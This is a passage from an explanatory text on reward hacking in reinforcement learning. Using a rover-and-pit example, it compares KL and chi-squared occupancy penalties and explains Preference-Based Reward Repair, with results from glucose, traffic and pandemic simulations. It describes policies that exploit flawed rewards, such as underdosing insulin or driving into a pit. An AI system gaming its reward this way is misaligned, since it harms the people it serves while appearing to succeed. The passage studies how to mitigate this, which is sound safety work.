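The penalty above compares actions, so it can miss small changes that add up. Suppose the reference policy moves the rover 10 centimetres left or right at random on each of 100 steps, and a pit begins 3 metres to the left of the start. The rover ends up at least 3 metres to the left in about 0.2% of runs. If a new policy moves left 60% of the time instead of 50%, the KL penalty is only 0.02 per step, but the rover ends up that far left in about 18% of runs.

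Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The flawed reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy looked similar when they compared actions, yet the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action, written $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ and $\mu_0(s,a)$, with a different measure of distance:

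$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy visits states that the reference policy rarely reaches. In the glucose task, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and optimizing the flawed reward without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the reference policy. The best $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. Penalties on visited states and actions also did better than penalties on actions alone in traffic and pandemic simulations and in a small grid world.

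Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The bound depends on the correlation $r$ between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour, and it leads them to recommend a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Following this recommendation is unsafe for the rover, because the reward model is exactly right on every recording, so $r=1$ and the recommended penalty is zero. The bound still holds, but only for policies that never visit a state–action pair missing from the reference behaviour. That condition keeps the rover out of the pit, but the team would have to enforce it separately, so a good fit to safe recordings does not justify weakening the penalty.

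It is also harder to penalise visited states on a physical robot. A program can calculate the action penalty before the robot moves, because it needs only the two policies' action probabilities. To estimate which states a new policy visits, Laidlaw and colleagues run the policy in a simulator and train a network to distinguish its states from the reference policy's. Without a simulator, the rover would have to drive into the pit before a program could calculate the penalty for doing so.

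### Optimizing a little, then asking again

A guard or a penalty leaves the reward wrong. The team can instead let the optimizer find the mistake, have a person correct it, and continue. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a flawed reward, written by hand in their tests, and a reference policy. Each round has three steps:

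1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Have a person compare its runs with runs of the reference policy.
3. Fit a correction $g$ to the comparisons so far, and add it to the original reward.

A rover team could start with the reward learned from safe comparisons and use a policy that imitates the operators as the reference policy. In the first round, the optimized rover drives into the pit, the reference rover goes around it, and the person prefers the reference run. The safe recordings lacked this comparison. Comparing two optimized runs would be less useful, because both might end in the pit.

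The comparison shows that the short route should score lower than the safe one, but the program could achieve this by lowering the short route's score or by raising the safe route's. The loss function favours lowering:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(A)^2+g(B)^2\big]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\text{preferred})^2\big]$$

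$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $g(A)$ is the total correction along trajectory $A$. The middle term discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. For pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, the last term discourages corrections along the trajectory the person preferred.

The short route starts 2 points ahead of the safe one. To predict a 95% chance that the person picks the safe route, the program has to move the short route to about 3 points behind, a shift of 5. An ordinary fit might raise the safe route's score by 2.5 and lower the short route's by 2.5. With the last term, the program instead makes most of the shift by lowering the short route's score. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so the program can still raise scores that were too low.

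Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, using a script to make the comparisons from the true reward. After two rounds, the method beat every alternative on three tasks and tied with one on traffic. By the end, on every task, it matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch and the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' state-based penalties. It also beat its own reference policy on every task. With the ordinary loss, results were worse and less stable on all four tasks, partly because the program raised the scores of the reference policy's poor actions.

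The repaired reward isn't always safe to reuse. When it was optimized for longer than during the repair, performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell on the glucose task. There is also a proof that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, but it assumes unlimited rounds, unlimited data, and people who always prefer the run with less regret.

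### Who pays for the comparison

The drawback on a physical machine is that the robot has to make each mistake before anyone can correct it. If closing one shortcut leads the optimizer to choose a route into another pit, the team loses a second rover. The first correction may also be too small to keep the rover off a route that only sometimes ends in the pit.

Guarantees about average performance don't prevent this. For a version of the method with extra exploration, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A team could still wreck a rover in each of the first ten rounds without violating that bound.

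Repeated repair therefore suits simulators and machines whose failures do little harm. When a small quadcopter crashes and needs a minute to reset, a person can compare the crash with a good flight. Nobody would run the flawed policy on a diabetes patient just to obtain such a comparison. A simulator avoids the harm, but it helps only if it includes the hazard.

Combining the remedies could make real trials less dangerous. A strong penalty keeps each new policy close to the last one, a guard stops the rover at the edge, and the recorder logs what the policy proposed. A person can reject the proposal without the rover having to carry it out. The guard must be able to recognise the pit, and the combination works best when danger increases gradually. It is less suited to the porcelain cup, because there is no slightly riskier version of opening the gripper to try first.
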